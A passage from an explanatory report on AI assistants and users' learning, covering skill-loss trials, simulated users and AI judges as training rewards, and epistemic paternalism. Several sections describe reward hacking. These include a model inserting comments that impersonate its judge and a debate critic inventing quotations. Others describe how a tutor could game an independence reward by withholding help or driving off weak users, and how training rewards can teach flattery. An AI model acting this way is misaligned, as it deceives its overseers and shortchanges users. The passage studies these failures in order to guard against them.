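The 21-point figure compares judgements of the same items before and after the discussion. The researchers had already removed the six items, out of 55, that their system got wrong, so the chatbot should nearly always have argued for the truth. The 15.3-point figure compares participants' performance with their own a month earlier, just after their first session with the chatbot. Nobody did the same task for a month without AI, so dependence on the chatbot could explain the fall, but so could boredom or harder items in the last session.

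Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. So there is no sign that people learned to spot fakes, but the study doesn't establish that they got worse either. Rani and colleagues emphasise that accuracy measured after using the chatbot fell more steeply than accuracy measured before. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, with a margin of about 12 points either way, based on a rough calculation from the published errors.

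The sample is also small. Of 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67. Each judged only four items per phase, so one mistake changed a person's score by 25 points. The paper reports 4,536 ratings, although 67 people judging 12 items in each of three sessions would produce only 2,412. A 15-point fall is probably too large to be chance, but its cause is still unknown.

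### Trials that took the assistant away

Randomly assigning some people to work without AI removes many of these doubts. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial took place at one large school in Turkey and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a guarded version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some without AI.

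*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments on fractions and reading comprehension, with 1,222 participants in total. In the fractions experiments, the assistant had each solution ready, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave participants three more problems.

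In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant that could write the full solution, and everyone then took a quiz without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates, only some of whom could use AI, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Fan also describes a trial by Barcaui, in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot and took a surprise test 45 days later.

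The table compares each AI group with the group that had no AI.

| Trial | With the assistant | Unaided, same session | Unaided, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Grades 48% higher | Grades 17% lower | Not tested |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Grades 127% higher | No detectable difference | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | Higher | 71% solved, against 77% | Not tested |
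| Liu and colleagues, reading | Higher | 76% solved, against 89% | Not tested |
| Shen and Tamkin | No clear gain in speed | 15 points lower | Not tested |
| Contractor and Reyes | Better essays | 7.2 points higher | 3.9 points higher after a week |
| Barcaui, as reported by Fan | Not reported | Not reported | 11 points lower after 45 days |

The figures for school mathematics are percentages of the comparison group's grades, not percentage points. Shen and Tamkin call their result a 17% reduction, but a drop of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, gives slightly different averages of 50% and 67%.

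Performance with the assistant did not reliably predict what people could do alone. The guarded tutor raised practice grades far more than the ordinary chatbot did, but students who used it did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) reports a similar gap for 148 students learning to write mathematical proofs. Those with an AI tutor did better on homework, but the effect on their exam results was not significant.

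Unaided tests measure willingness to try as well as ability. Liu and colleagues let participants skip problems and counted skipped problems as unsolved. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped 8% of the test problems and the others skipped 1%, so skipping could account for about half of the 13-point difference in solved problems. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so people who had just lost an assistant may have been less willing to try, even if they were no less able.

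The undergraduates are the main exception to the pattern of losses. They had a fixed amount of time, and those with AI spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching. The programmers were told to finish as fast as they could. The undergraduates' test also covered facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain well, whereas skill at fractions and at fixing code may depend more on practice. Either difference could explain the opposite results, but the trials differ in too many other ways to tell whether either does.

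Only two of these trials tested people after a delay, and their results point in opposite directions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of the same experiments and concludes that they don't by themselves establish durable skill loss. There is fairly good evidence that AI can reduce unaided performance minutes later, but little evidence about its effects over months of ordinary use.

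### Which ways of using the assistant preserved learning

In the second fractions experiment, 61% of people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use.

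| Pattern | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The first and fourth patterns look almost identical while the code is being written and differ mainly in the questions afterwards. Among the undergraduates, too, those who used AI to explain ideas kept their gains. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but not a week later when they wrote alone.

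People chose these patterns themselves, so the comparisons may partly reflect existing differences between them. In the fractions experiment, participants who said they had not used the available AI solved 89% of the later problems, compared with 77% for people who never had access. The participants who didn't use it were probably more capable or more motivated to begin with, since ignoring a chatbot is unlikely to improve anyone's skill with fractions.

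Stronger evidence comes from trials that assigned the form of help at random. The two mathematics tutors used the same model, but the one that gave hints, so that students still had to do the work, largely avoided the harm. Fan also describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which learners did the work themselves. In it, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the skills measured.

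This kind of help can look worse while it is happening. In the misinformation study, guiding questions from the chatbot correlated with slightly lower accuracy on fake items during the conversation (−0.18) and higher accuracy on new fake items afterwards (0.29). These were two of many exploratory correlations, so they are only suggestive. If the pattern is real, rewarding accuracy during the conversation would train the chatbot to stop asking guiding questions, as would rewarding self-rated understanding.

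### Misjudging one's own ability

People who work with AI can mistake the joint result for their own. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people used a language model on logic problems like those on American law school admissions tests. They scored about 3 points higher than a reference group but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. In another experiment that Koch discusses, people who had worked with a confident AI remained more confident after it was gone.

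*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a board-game experiment in which players with AI help finished with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for players without it. They also rated their own performance higher, which was reasonable given their scores. But they had no reliable advantage in later rounds without help, and those who did best with the AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). A good assisted score was therefore a misleading guide to a player's own skill, though the correlation doesn't show that the help made players worse, since weaker players may have relied on it more.

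Students in the school trial made the same mistake. According to Knowledge at Wharton, even high-achieving students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. A student who thinks she has mastered a topic has little reason to practise it, so this mistake can prolong the loss.

AI use doesn't always make people overestimate their abilities, however. The programmers who used AI reported learning less than those who didn't, and they had in fact learned less. Undergraduates who had used AI estimated its effect on their test scores fairly accurately, while those who hadn't used it expected too large a benefit. In the white blood cell experiment, cautious AI predictions left people less overconfident when they worked alone.

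### Should people be able to manage alone?

All of this assumes that unaided ability is worth having, which is debatable for many tasks. People rely on doctors, maps and calculators without being able to do the same work themselves. This lets each person learn a few things well, and practising a skill that a tool can reliably replace takes time from learning something else. If the user will still have the assistant next month, a test without it may measure an ability they will never need. Shen and Tamkin accept that remembering the exact syntax of code will matter less as AI tools spread.

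They reply that somebody still has to notice when the code is wrong. In their study, the gap between programmers who used AI and those who didn't was largest on questions about finding errors, possibly because those without AI had run into more errors and fixed them. Liu and colleagues add that some skills help people learn others. A calculator can handle fractions, but a child who never learns them will struggle with algebra. They compare a good assistant to a mentor, who eventually stops solving a student's problems and makes her try.

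The comparison with a mentor fits some requests better than others. Someone who hires a plumber wants a working pipe and would be annoyed to get a lesson. People also don't always need to be able to do a task to notice an error in it. The woman with the supplement can measure her blood pressure without knowing how to appraise a trial. A programmer can run a test on code she could not have written, though she may not know which test to run.

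Much of the dispute therefore depends on how often the assistant fails and how much harm a failure does. Suppose a user faces a certain task 100 times a year. The assistant is unavailable twice and wrong in 5% of the other cases. If she learns to do the task herself, she can handle 80% of the cases where it is unavailable and catch 60% of its errors, which prevents about 4.5 failures a year. If learning takes 20 hours, the benefit exceeds the effort within a year only if an average failure would waste more than about four and a half hours of her time or do equivalent harm. Choosing a bad film does less harm than that, but preventing a single error in a dose of medicine could justify the 20 hours.

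A more reliable assistant weakens the case for learning to do a task oneself, but people also tend to give more important work to a tool they trust, so the remaining failures do more harm. The value of learning also depends on what the user wants. A student usually wants to become more capable, whether or not she enjoys the learning, while someone translating a menu just wants to know what it says. Society may need only some people who can check the AI's work, but those people often learn by doing the simple tasks that beginners now give to AI.

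### How a reward for independence could be gamed

Suppose a developer makes independence the training target and rewards an assistant when users later do well without it. None of the trials above trained a model this way, but the incentives are fairly easy to work out.

The simplest way to make users look independent is to help them less. In the invented example below, the developer rewards a small gap between assisted and unaided scores.

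| Assistant | Score with it | Score alone, a month later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Unhelpful | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The unhelpful assistant earns the higher reward, although its users do worse on both tests. Rewarding only the later score avoids this absurd result but gives no credit for immediate help. The assistant would refuse to answer someone with a deadline in an hour if refusing might add a point to her score next month. A delayed test would at least give a tutor a reason to set independent work, which EDUARDO's training had eliminated.

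Withholding help may not teach people much. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan summarises, students who received direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work compared with students who received only prompts to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts.

An assistant could also earn reward by concentrating on people who would improve anyway. Suppose only students who get lessons are tested, and motivated students gain 20 points in a month with any tutor while unmotivated ones gain 5. The assistant then earns more reward by giving long lessons to motivated students and short answers to the others. Subtracting starting scores doesn't solve this, because the groups improve at different rates. The developer would have to randomly assign similar students to different versions of the assistant, test all of them, and reward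 only the difference in results between versions.

The loss of the weakest users is probably the hardest problem to see in the data. Suppose 50 strong students would score 80% on the later test and 50 weak ones would score 40%, for an average of 60%. If a demanding tutor drives away 30 of the weak students before the test, the average of the remaining students is about 69%. The tutor appears to have raised scores by about 9 points, even though it taught the students nothing.

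Uneven exclusions probably inflated the result of the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people who had practiced without AI later outscored those who had practiced with it by 17 points. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, since the assistant could solve the problems for them. The group without AI therefore lost more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test before anyone had AI, and the gap was 6 points, though other details had also changed.

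A developer can guard against this by testing everyone who started, if necessary paying those who left to come back. Counting people who leave as having gained nothing is cheaper, but it still rewards a tutor for driving away anyone whose score was about to fall.

The later test also needs supervision to make sure participants work without AI, because otherwise it can become another measure of assisted performance. In an early pilot for the programming study, 35% of participants in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use.

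Even with a well-designed test, a developer would need roughly 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, the size of the undergraduates' gain after a week. That is practical for comparing two finished assistants, but the later test's scores, like delayed satisfaction ratings, come too late and cover too few responses to work well as a training reward.

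## Simulated users and AI judges as the source of reward

Tests with real users are too slow and too few to guide a training run, so developers often use language models to play the user, grade the answers, or both. The reward then depends on how well those models imitate people or judge the truth.

### Why people rarely supply the reward

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between paid workers and AI assistants, which lasted more than 20 minutes on average. A conversation about writing a document cost $6.50 with a person and about $0.10 with a simulated user, a language model that plays the person's part. At those rates, 500,000 such conversations for a training run would cost $3.25 million with people and about $50,000 with simulated users. The people would also spend about 167,000 hours on them.

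A test of what users remember after a month has the same problem as delayed satisfaction ratings, because the model changes many times before the first score arrives.

The results are also noisy. Suppose 70% of users answer a question correctly after talking to the current assistant, and 75% do so after talking to a new version. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, using a test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

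*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.70 · 0.30 + 0.75 · 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket reflects how much right-or-wrong answers vary between people. Comparing two versions of an assistant on one question per person takes about 2,500 people in total. Asking each person ten questions reduces this number less than tenfold, because people who get one question right tend to get others right too. If the correlation between one person's results on different questions is 0.1, about 240 people per group, or 480 in total, would be enough.

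Training doesn't need a clear result for every response, since random errors tend to cancel out over many updates. But a single comparison will often favour the worse version, as in the example of the two shops.

### What a simulated user has to reproduce

To provide a useful reward, a simulated user has to resemble real users in their initial beliefs, the mistakes they make, what they forget, and how much they trust the assistant. Most importantly, each answer has to change the simulated user's beliefs in the way it would change a real user's.

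If a simulated user already knows the evidence on a supplement, its answers can't show whether an assistant has taught it anything. A simulated user that never forgets will reward long explanations, and one that believes everything will reward claims made without evidence. The simulated users in earlier sections modelled only parts of how a real user knows, remembers and believes things. The surrogate reader took every figure literally, the simulated buyer was set up to want one listed feature, and the frozen student remembered only the text it was given.

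A simulated user can match real users' average scores and still give a harmful reward. Suppose candid answers raise real users' accuracy by 12 points and flattering answers lower it by 4, while simulated users gain 2 points from candid answers and 6 from flattering ones. If the assistant gives each kind of answer half the time, both groups gain 4 points on average, so comparing the averages would not reveal the difference. But training with these simulated users would teach the assistant to flatter.

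### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users differ most visibly from real ones in how they write. In Dou and colleagues' mathematics tutoring task, people's messages averaged 15.5 words, while those of a simulated user with a simple prompt averaged almost 90. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar gap for conversational search, with 37.5 words per message against 12.8 for real users. Telling the model to be terse, or showing it real messages, changed such statistics, but a classifier still recognised the simulated sessions with a score of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adjusting the model's parameters worked better than changing the prompt. The unadjusted model was already good at judging which passages were relevant to a search, so a model can be a good judge even if it imitates users poorly.

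Long messages might not matter much if simulated users otherwise reacted as people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by comparing 31 simulators with 451 people. The people played the customer in 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks, with the same AI agent.

The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and adjusted to the agent's mistakes when a person might have objected. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. The simulators also rated the agent too highly; GPT-5.1, for example, overrated it by 18% of the scale. On an index of overall similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable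 models did not reliably imitate people better. The people in the study were also playing assigned roles, so the results may not reflect how customers behave when their own money is at stake.

Simulators can also miss much of the variety among real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and finds a large gap in the range of behaviour. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards closing this gap.

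Dou and colleagues report the most encouraging results. They gave each simulated user a profile of a real person, including how long that person's messages were and how often they asked for clarification. A language model then rated the assistant's performance with the simulated user, and the researchers compared its ratings with the real person's. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rank the assistant's performance in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

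| What the researchers compared | Mathematics tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups of conversations | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Each of the 27 groups combined one assistant with one level of difficulty or type of document. The researchers emphasise these grouped figures, which suggest that simulated users can help compare finished assistants. The low figure for nine writing assistants may not mean much, because people rated most of those assistants almost equally.

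But a training reward scores single conversations, where the agreement was much weaker. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because people differ from one another. In 12 of 34 pairs of people who had used the same tutor on the same problem, one found the right answer and the other didn't. Even a perfect imitation of a typical user would often fail to predict whether a particular person found the right answer.

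The profiles also came from the conversations the simulated users were imitating, so they contained information a developer wouldn't have about a new user. The study compared ratings and finished work, but didn't measure whether the assistant changed the beliefs of simulated and real users in the same way.

### Training against different simulated users

A more direct way to judge a simulated user is to train an assistant with it and then have people use the assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did this with a small, 3-billion-parameter assistant. They trained one copy against a model instructed to role-play a user, and another against a version of the same model trained on real users' messages. In both cases, AI judges provided the reward by scoring each conversation from 0 to 10.

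The researchers then compared each trained assistant with the original. On a benchmark built from real conversations, a different set of AI judges checked each reply against a list of requirements. In a separate study, 283 people talked to the assistants and chose the ones they preferred.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate over the original, AI judges | Win rate over the original, people |
|---|---|---|
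| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training against the role-playing model produced a small but clear improvement according to the AI judges, but people showed no detectable preference. The two tests used different conversations, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Still, a developer who relied on the AI-judged benchmark would have reported progress that users didn't notice.

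Learning from real messages clearly helped here, but it doesn't guarantee a good simulated user. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the similarity index, below most of the general models. The four models were fairly small, and playing an assigned customer differs from ordinary chat. A simulator that works for one task may therefore not work for another.

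Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues also reported only which assistant they preferred. They could have preferred an assistant that left them with worse beliefs, as can happen with other forms of approval.

### Do AI judges change their minds as people do?

A developer might also use AI judges to find out whether a way of presenting evidence helps people reach the truth. This works only if the judges respond to arguments as people do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people and models on the same kind of debate.

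The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether humans have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. Where one side was overrepresented, the researchers randomly removed some responses so that about half the participants in each condition started with the true general belief.

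Participants then chose between two more specific claims and rated their confidence. One pair of claims was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only supported research and then lost interest. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, 92 people chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from the wrong claim to the right one, and 4% switched the other way.

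The AI judges already knew most of the facts, so the researchers assigned them beliefs by writing either the true or the false general statement into each model's instructions. They told each model to judge from that perspective, but to change its judgment if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They also tested the models without an assigned belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate.

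| AI judge | With an assigned belief | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% → 60.9% | 86.4% → 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% → 60.1% | 91.8% → 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% → 53.8% | 92.9% → 96.0% |

These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly when they had an assigned belief, and GPT-5.2 improved significantly when it had none. The other changes in the table could be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and one of them fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without an assigned belief.

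People's final accuracy was not clearly better than a coin toss. They started below 50%, and with 92 participants the margin of error on their final accuracy is about 10 points. The models in the table without assigned beliefs were right at least 79% of the time after debate, so on these questions a developer who wanted to know which claim was true would do better to ask one of those models than a member of the public.

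Another part of the study bears on whether a model can predict how people will respond. In it, 80 people questioned a single adviser who argued for an assigned claim, right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 did the same with assigned beliefs, and its average accuracy changed almost exactly as people's did.

| Measure, before and after the adviser | People | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 51.3% → 48.8% | 51.5% → 48.0% |
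| Accuracy, true general belief | 60.4% → 58.3% | 92.0% → 75.0% |
| Accuracy, false general belief | 37.5% → 34.4% | 11.0% → 21.0% |
| Average confidence | 57% → 73% | 85% → 79% |

Claude and people had similar averages but behaved quite differently. Claude became less accurate when it started with the true belief and more accurate when it started with the false one, while people's accuracy barely changed in either group. People also became more confident, whereas Claude became less confident. A reward based on Claude's confidence would not have reflected the overconfidence that the adviser produced in people.

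Assigned beliefs may be part of the problem. A model told to believe something false still has access to the truth, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that its answers may reflect how it weighs conflicting instructions. The results also depend heavily on the choice of model. A developer using Claude Sonnet 4 would have concluded that debate doesn't help people, while one using Gemini 2.5 Pro would have expected a gain of about 10 points, and only the test on people could show which was closer.

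### Training with an opponent

Training against an AI judge can also lead to over-optimisation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tracks this process in detail. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's judgements provide the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting faults in how the reward is assigned.

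Researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes for "correct". The researchers used the known correct answers only to track accuracy and the quality of the judge's verdicts.

With only this judge, the reward kept rising while the verdicts became less and less related to the truth. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. The model learned tricks such as declaring a problem flawed and inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a reviewer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

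In the debate version, a critic read each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The researchers trained the same model as both solver and critic. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. This rewarded the critic for exposing tricks that the judge might otherwise accept. The judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

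| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers, but the gain was only about 2 points. Stopping training late also did little damage with the critic, which is more useful in practice because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks.

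Part of that stability may reflect slower training. The researchers made each update a quarter of its usual size to keep the debate stable, and only about half of the training examples improved the solver. Both changes would delay reward hacking, but they don't obviously explain the higher peak.

The debate also needed length limits. In early trials, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Instructions to be honest didn't prevent misleading criticism. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it got no reward for doing so. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the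 critic compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

Kenton and colleagues did not test the solutions on human readers, so nobody knows whether people would understand them better or be harder to mislead. The judge considered only whether the final answer was right, so the solver got no extra reward for leaving a reader better informed. People benefited from debate in the study by Carro and colleagues, but those debaters had not been trained against a judge. A critic that has learned to nitpick might confuse a person more than it confuses a model that can work through the mathematics itself. Questions about health or politics may be harder still, because a reader often has no calculation to check.

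### A check with real users

A developer who trains an assistant on simulated rewards can still test it on people. The test should use people whose messages and ratings weren't used to build the simulated user, the reward model or the assistant. It should also use questions that didn't appear in training, since the assistant might have learned arguments that work only on the training questions.

At each check, the developer would randomly assign people to the original assistant or the latest version and record their beliefs before they use it. Everyone, including those who stopped using the assistant, would take a test without its help immediately afterwards and another a month later. The study by Suh and colleagues comes closest to this design, but it measured preferences and had no delayed test.

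The developer should also decide in advance what result will stop training. One reasonable rule is to stop when the gain in simulated users is above the 95% confidence interval for the gain in real users. With 1,250 people in each group and accuracy around 70% to 75%, that interval extends about 3.5 percentage points on either side of the measured gain. The figures below are invented.

| Version | Gain in simulated users | Gain in real users | Decision |
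|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 points | +4 (0.5 to 7.5) | Continue |
| 2 | +9 points | +6 (2.5 to 9.5) | Continue |
| 3 | +14 points | +5 (1.5 to 8.5) | Stop and return to version 2 |

Real users of version 3 are still better off than users of the original, and the drop from 6 points to 5 could easily be noise. But the simulated users' scores no longer predict how real users fare, so the developer should improve the simulated users before training on their scores any further.

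The rule works only if the human test is large enough. With 100 people in each group, the interval for version 3 would run from about −7 to +17, and training would continue. Frequent checks, however, make it more likely that training stops by accident. Even if the simulated users were accurate throughout, ten independent checks would have about a 22% chance of stopping it at least once. Repeating the test with new people before abandoning a version would catch most of these false alarms.

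Between human tests, a developer can test the assistant with a simulated user that wasn't used in training. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when tested with a simulated user based on real messages. The assistant trained with that simulated user also did well with the role-playing models. This kind of test costs little and can reveal that an assistant has adapted too closely to one simulated user, but it can't detect a fault that all the simulated users share.

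The delayed test will often finish after the model has been trained further. The developer can save each version and wait for its test results before releasing it.

Choosing the version with the best results on people also makes it look better than it is. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and the developer tests each with its own two groups of 1,250 people. Through luck alone, the best result will overstate that version's gain by about 2.7 points on average. The final estimate should therefore come from people whose results were not used to choose the version.

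## Choosing and combining targets

A good test on real users can show whether an assistant improves their scores on some measure. The developer still has to decide which measure matters, and users may disagree. The woman who asks about her supplement may want reassurance, but a developer who trains for calibrated confidence has decided that she should get a probability instead.

### Improving people's beliefs without asking them

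Epistemic paternalism is the philosophical term for improving another person's beliefs without consulting them. Alvin Goldman's 1991 article of that name uses courts as a main example. Judges often keep a defendant's past convictions from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. If this works, jurors reach more accurate verdicts by hearing less evidence.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the practice in a 2013 book, also called *Epistemic Paternalism*. He defines a paternalist as someone who interferes with another person's inquiry without consulting them, aiming to improve what they believe. He argues that people are biased and underestimate their biases, so few will correct themselves unprompted. He would allow interference only where the evidence suggests it improves people's beliefs and makes nobody's worse. The practice in Goldman's four-person example would fail this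 condition because it raised the average credence in the truth but lowered the best-informed person's.

Developers nearly always train an assistant without consulting its users, because they choose the reward before any particular user arrives. How much the assistant interferes varies much more. An assistant that summarises five of twelve trials has left something out, but the woman can ask about the rest. An assistant that reports 10% so that she will settle at 30% has interfered far more seriously, because she has no reason to ask for the correct figure if she doesn't know hers is false.

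Critics of paternalism object that people are entitled to conduct their own inquiries, even if someone else could manage those inquiries better. This objection from autonomy applies even when the assistant is right. The jury rule is also easier to defend than a comparable rule for an assistant, because jurors decide someone else's fate, the rule is public, and lawyers can argue about it before a judge. The woman is deciding about her own body, and she usually can't inspect the reward that shaped the assistant's answer.

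A paternalist can reply that no assistant presents evidence neutrally. Every answer has some order, length and emphasis, and if the developer doesn't choose these for the user's benefit, they will result from whatever training happened to reward. This is a good reason to choose defaults carefully, but it doesn't justify hiding them from users or preventing users from changing them.

### Influence that users would endorse

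A developer could try to respect autonomy by aiming for influence that users would endorse on reflection, that is, if they understood how it worked and had time to think. This standard gives sensible results in easy cases. The players who saw an exaggerated tilt indicator would probably have approved, because they wanted to land safely and the display could still help them once they knew about it. The woman would probably resent the false 10%, and the trick would stop working once she found out.

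The standard is much harder to apply when the assistant has already changed how the user judges things. Suppose a year of agreeable conversations has persuaded the woman that trials reveal little about any one person and that she should judge a remedy by how she feels. Looking back, she approves of the conversations because she has given up the view of evidence that would have led her to object. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) describes the general problem. People often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear, but those who start with poor ways of judging evidence can't easily tell which methods are better, so poor methods can persist.

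Using the woman's standards from before that year avoids the circularity, but it would also count against good teaching. If she had spent the year learning to appraise trials, her earlier self might have dismissed half the lessons as pedantry. Requiring both her earlier and later selves to approve would rule out the flattery, but also some of the teaching.

A developer can at least measure how far an assistant shifts people's standards. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to use the assistant for a month or go without it, then ask both groups to judge the same conversations between strangers and the assistant. If 80% of users approve of the conversations and 50% of non-users do, a month of use has raised approval by 30 points. To learn whether users' judgement has improved or deteriorated, the researchers would also need questions with known answers. Forethought suggests a test of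 this kind, which checks whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after discussing related topics with an AI.

It also helps to ask people early. Forethought points out that people may be more enthusiastic about strong methods of inquiry before they learn that those methods will contradict them. The woman could decide before buying anything whether she wants the assistant to tell her bluntly when the evidence goes against something she is doing, since she might answer differently after spending $200 on supplements.

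### When the user only wants an answer

Many users want only the fact they asked for, such as the number of grams in an ounce, and an assistant that insisted on teaching them would be paternalistic and annoying. Accuracy is the obvious target here, and approval is a fair guide to length and tone.

A request for a quick answer can conflict with a goal the user set earlier. A student who asked in September for help learning algebra may in December demand the answer to question 7, ten minutes before a deadline. The September request is some evidence of what she would endorse on reflection, but she is entitled to change her mind. The assistant could give her the answer and offer to go through the method the next day.

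People who ask short questions may also be missing something important. If the woman asks only for the usual dose of her supplement, but has already mentioned the medicine that is unsafe to take with it, the assistant should add a one-sentence warning. She can read it in a few seconds, and the decision is still hers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 edition) prohibits the assistant from steering users towards its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. By default, the assistant should follow the evidence on factual questions. It should not mislead people by stating falsehoods or deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. In one example about a big life decision,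 the assistant should ask the user when her feelings started to change rather than tell her that things are over and she should move on. A later revision, described in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has similar aims. Anthropic wants Claude to be truthful and calibrated, to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. The constitution also applies a version of reflective endorsement: relying on Claude for a task is fine if the user would endorse doing so on reflection. For example, Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn to program.

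The companies differ on how firm a rule honesty should be. Anthropic treats it as close to absolute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override, so that any departure stays visible. That makes it visible to whoever gave the instruction, who may not be the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells a chatbot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and if a user asks, the approved reply is that it isn't sure. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages.

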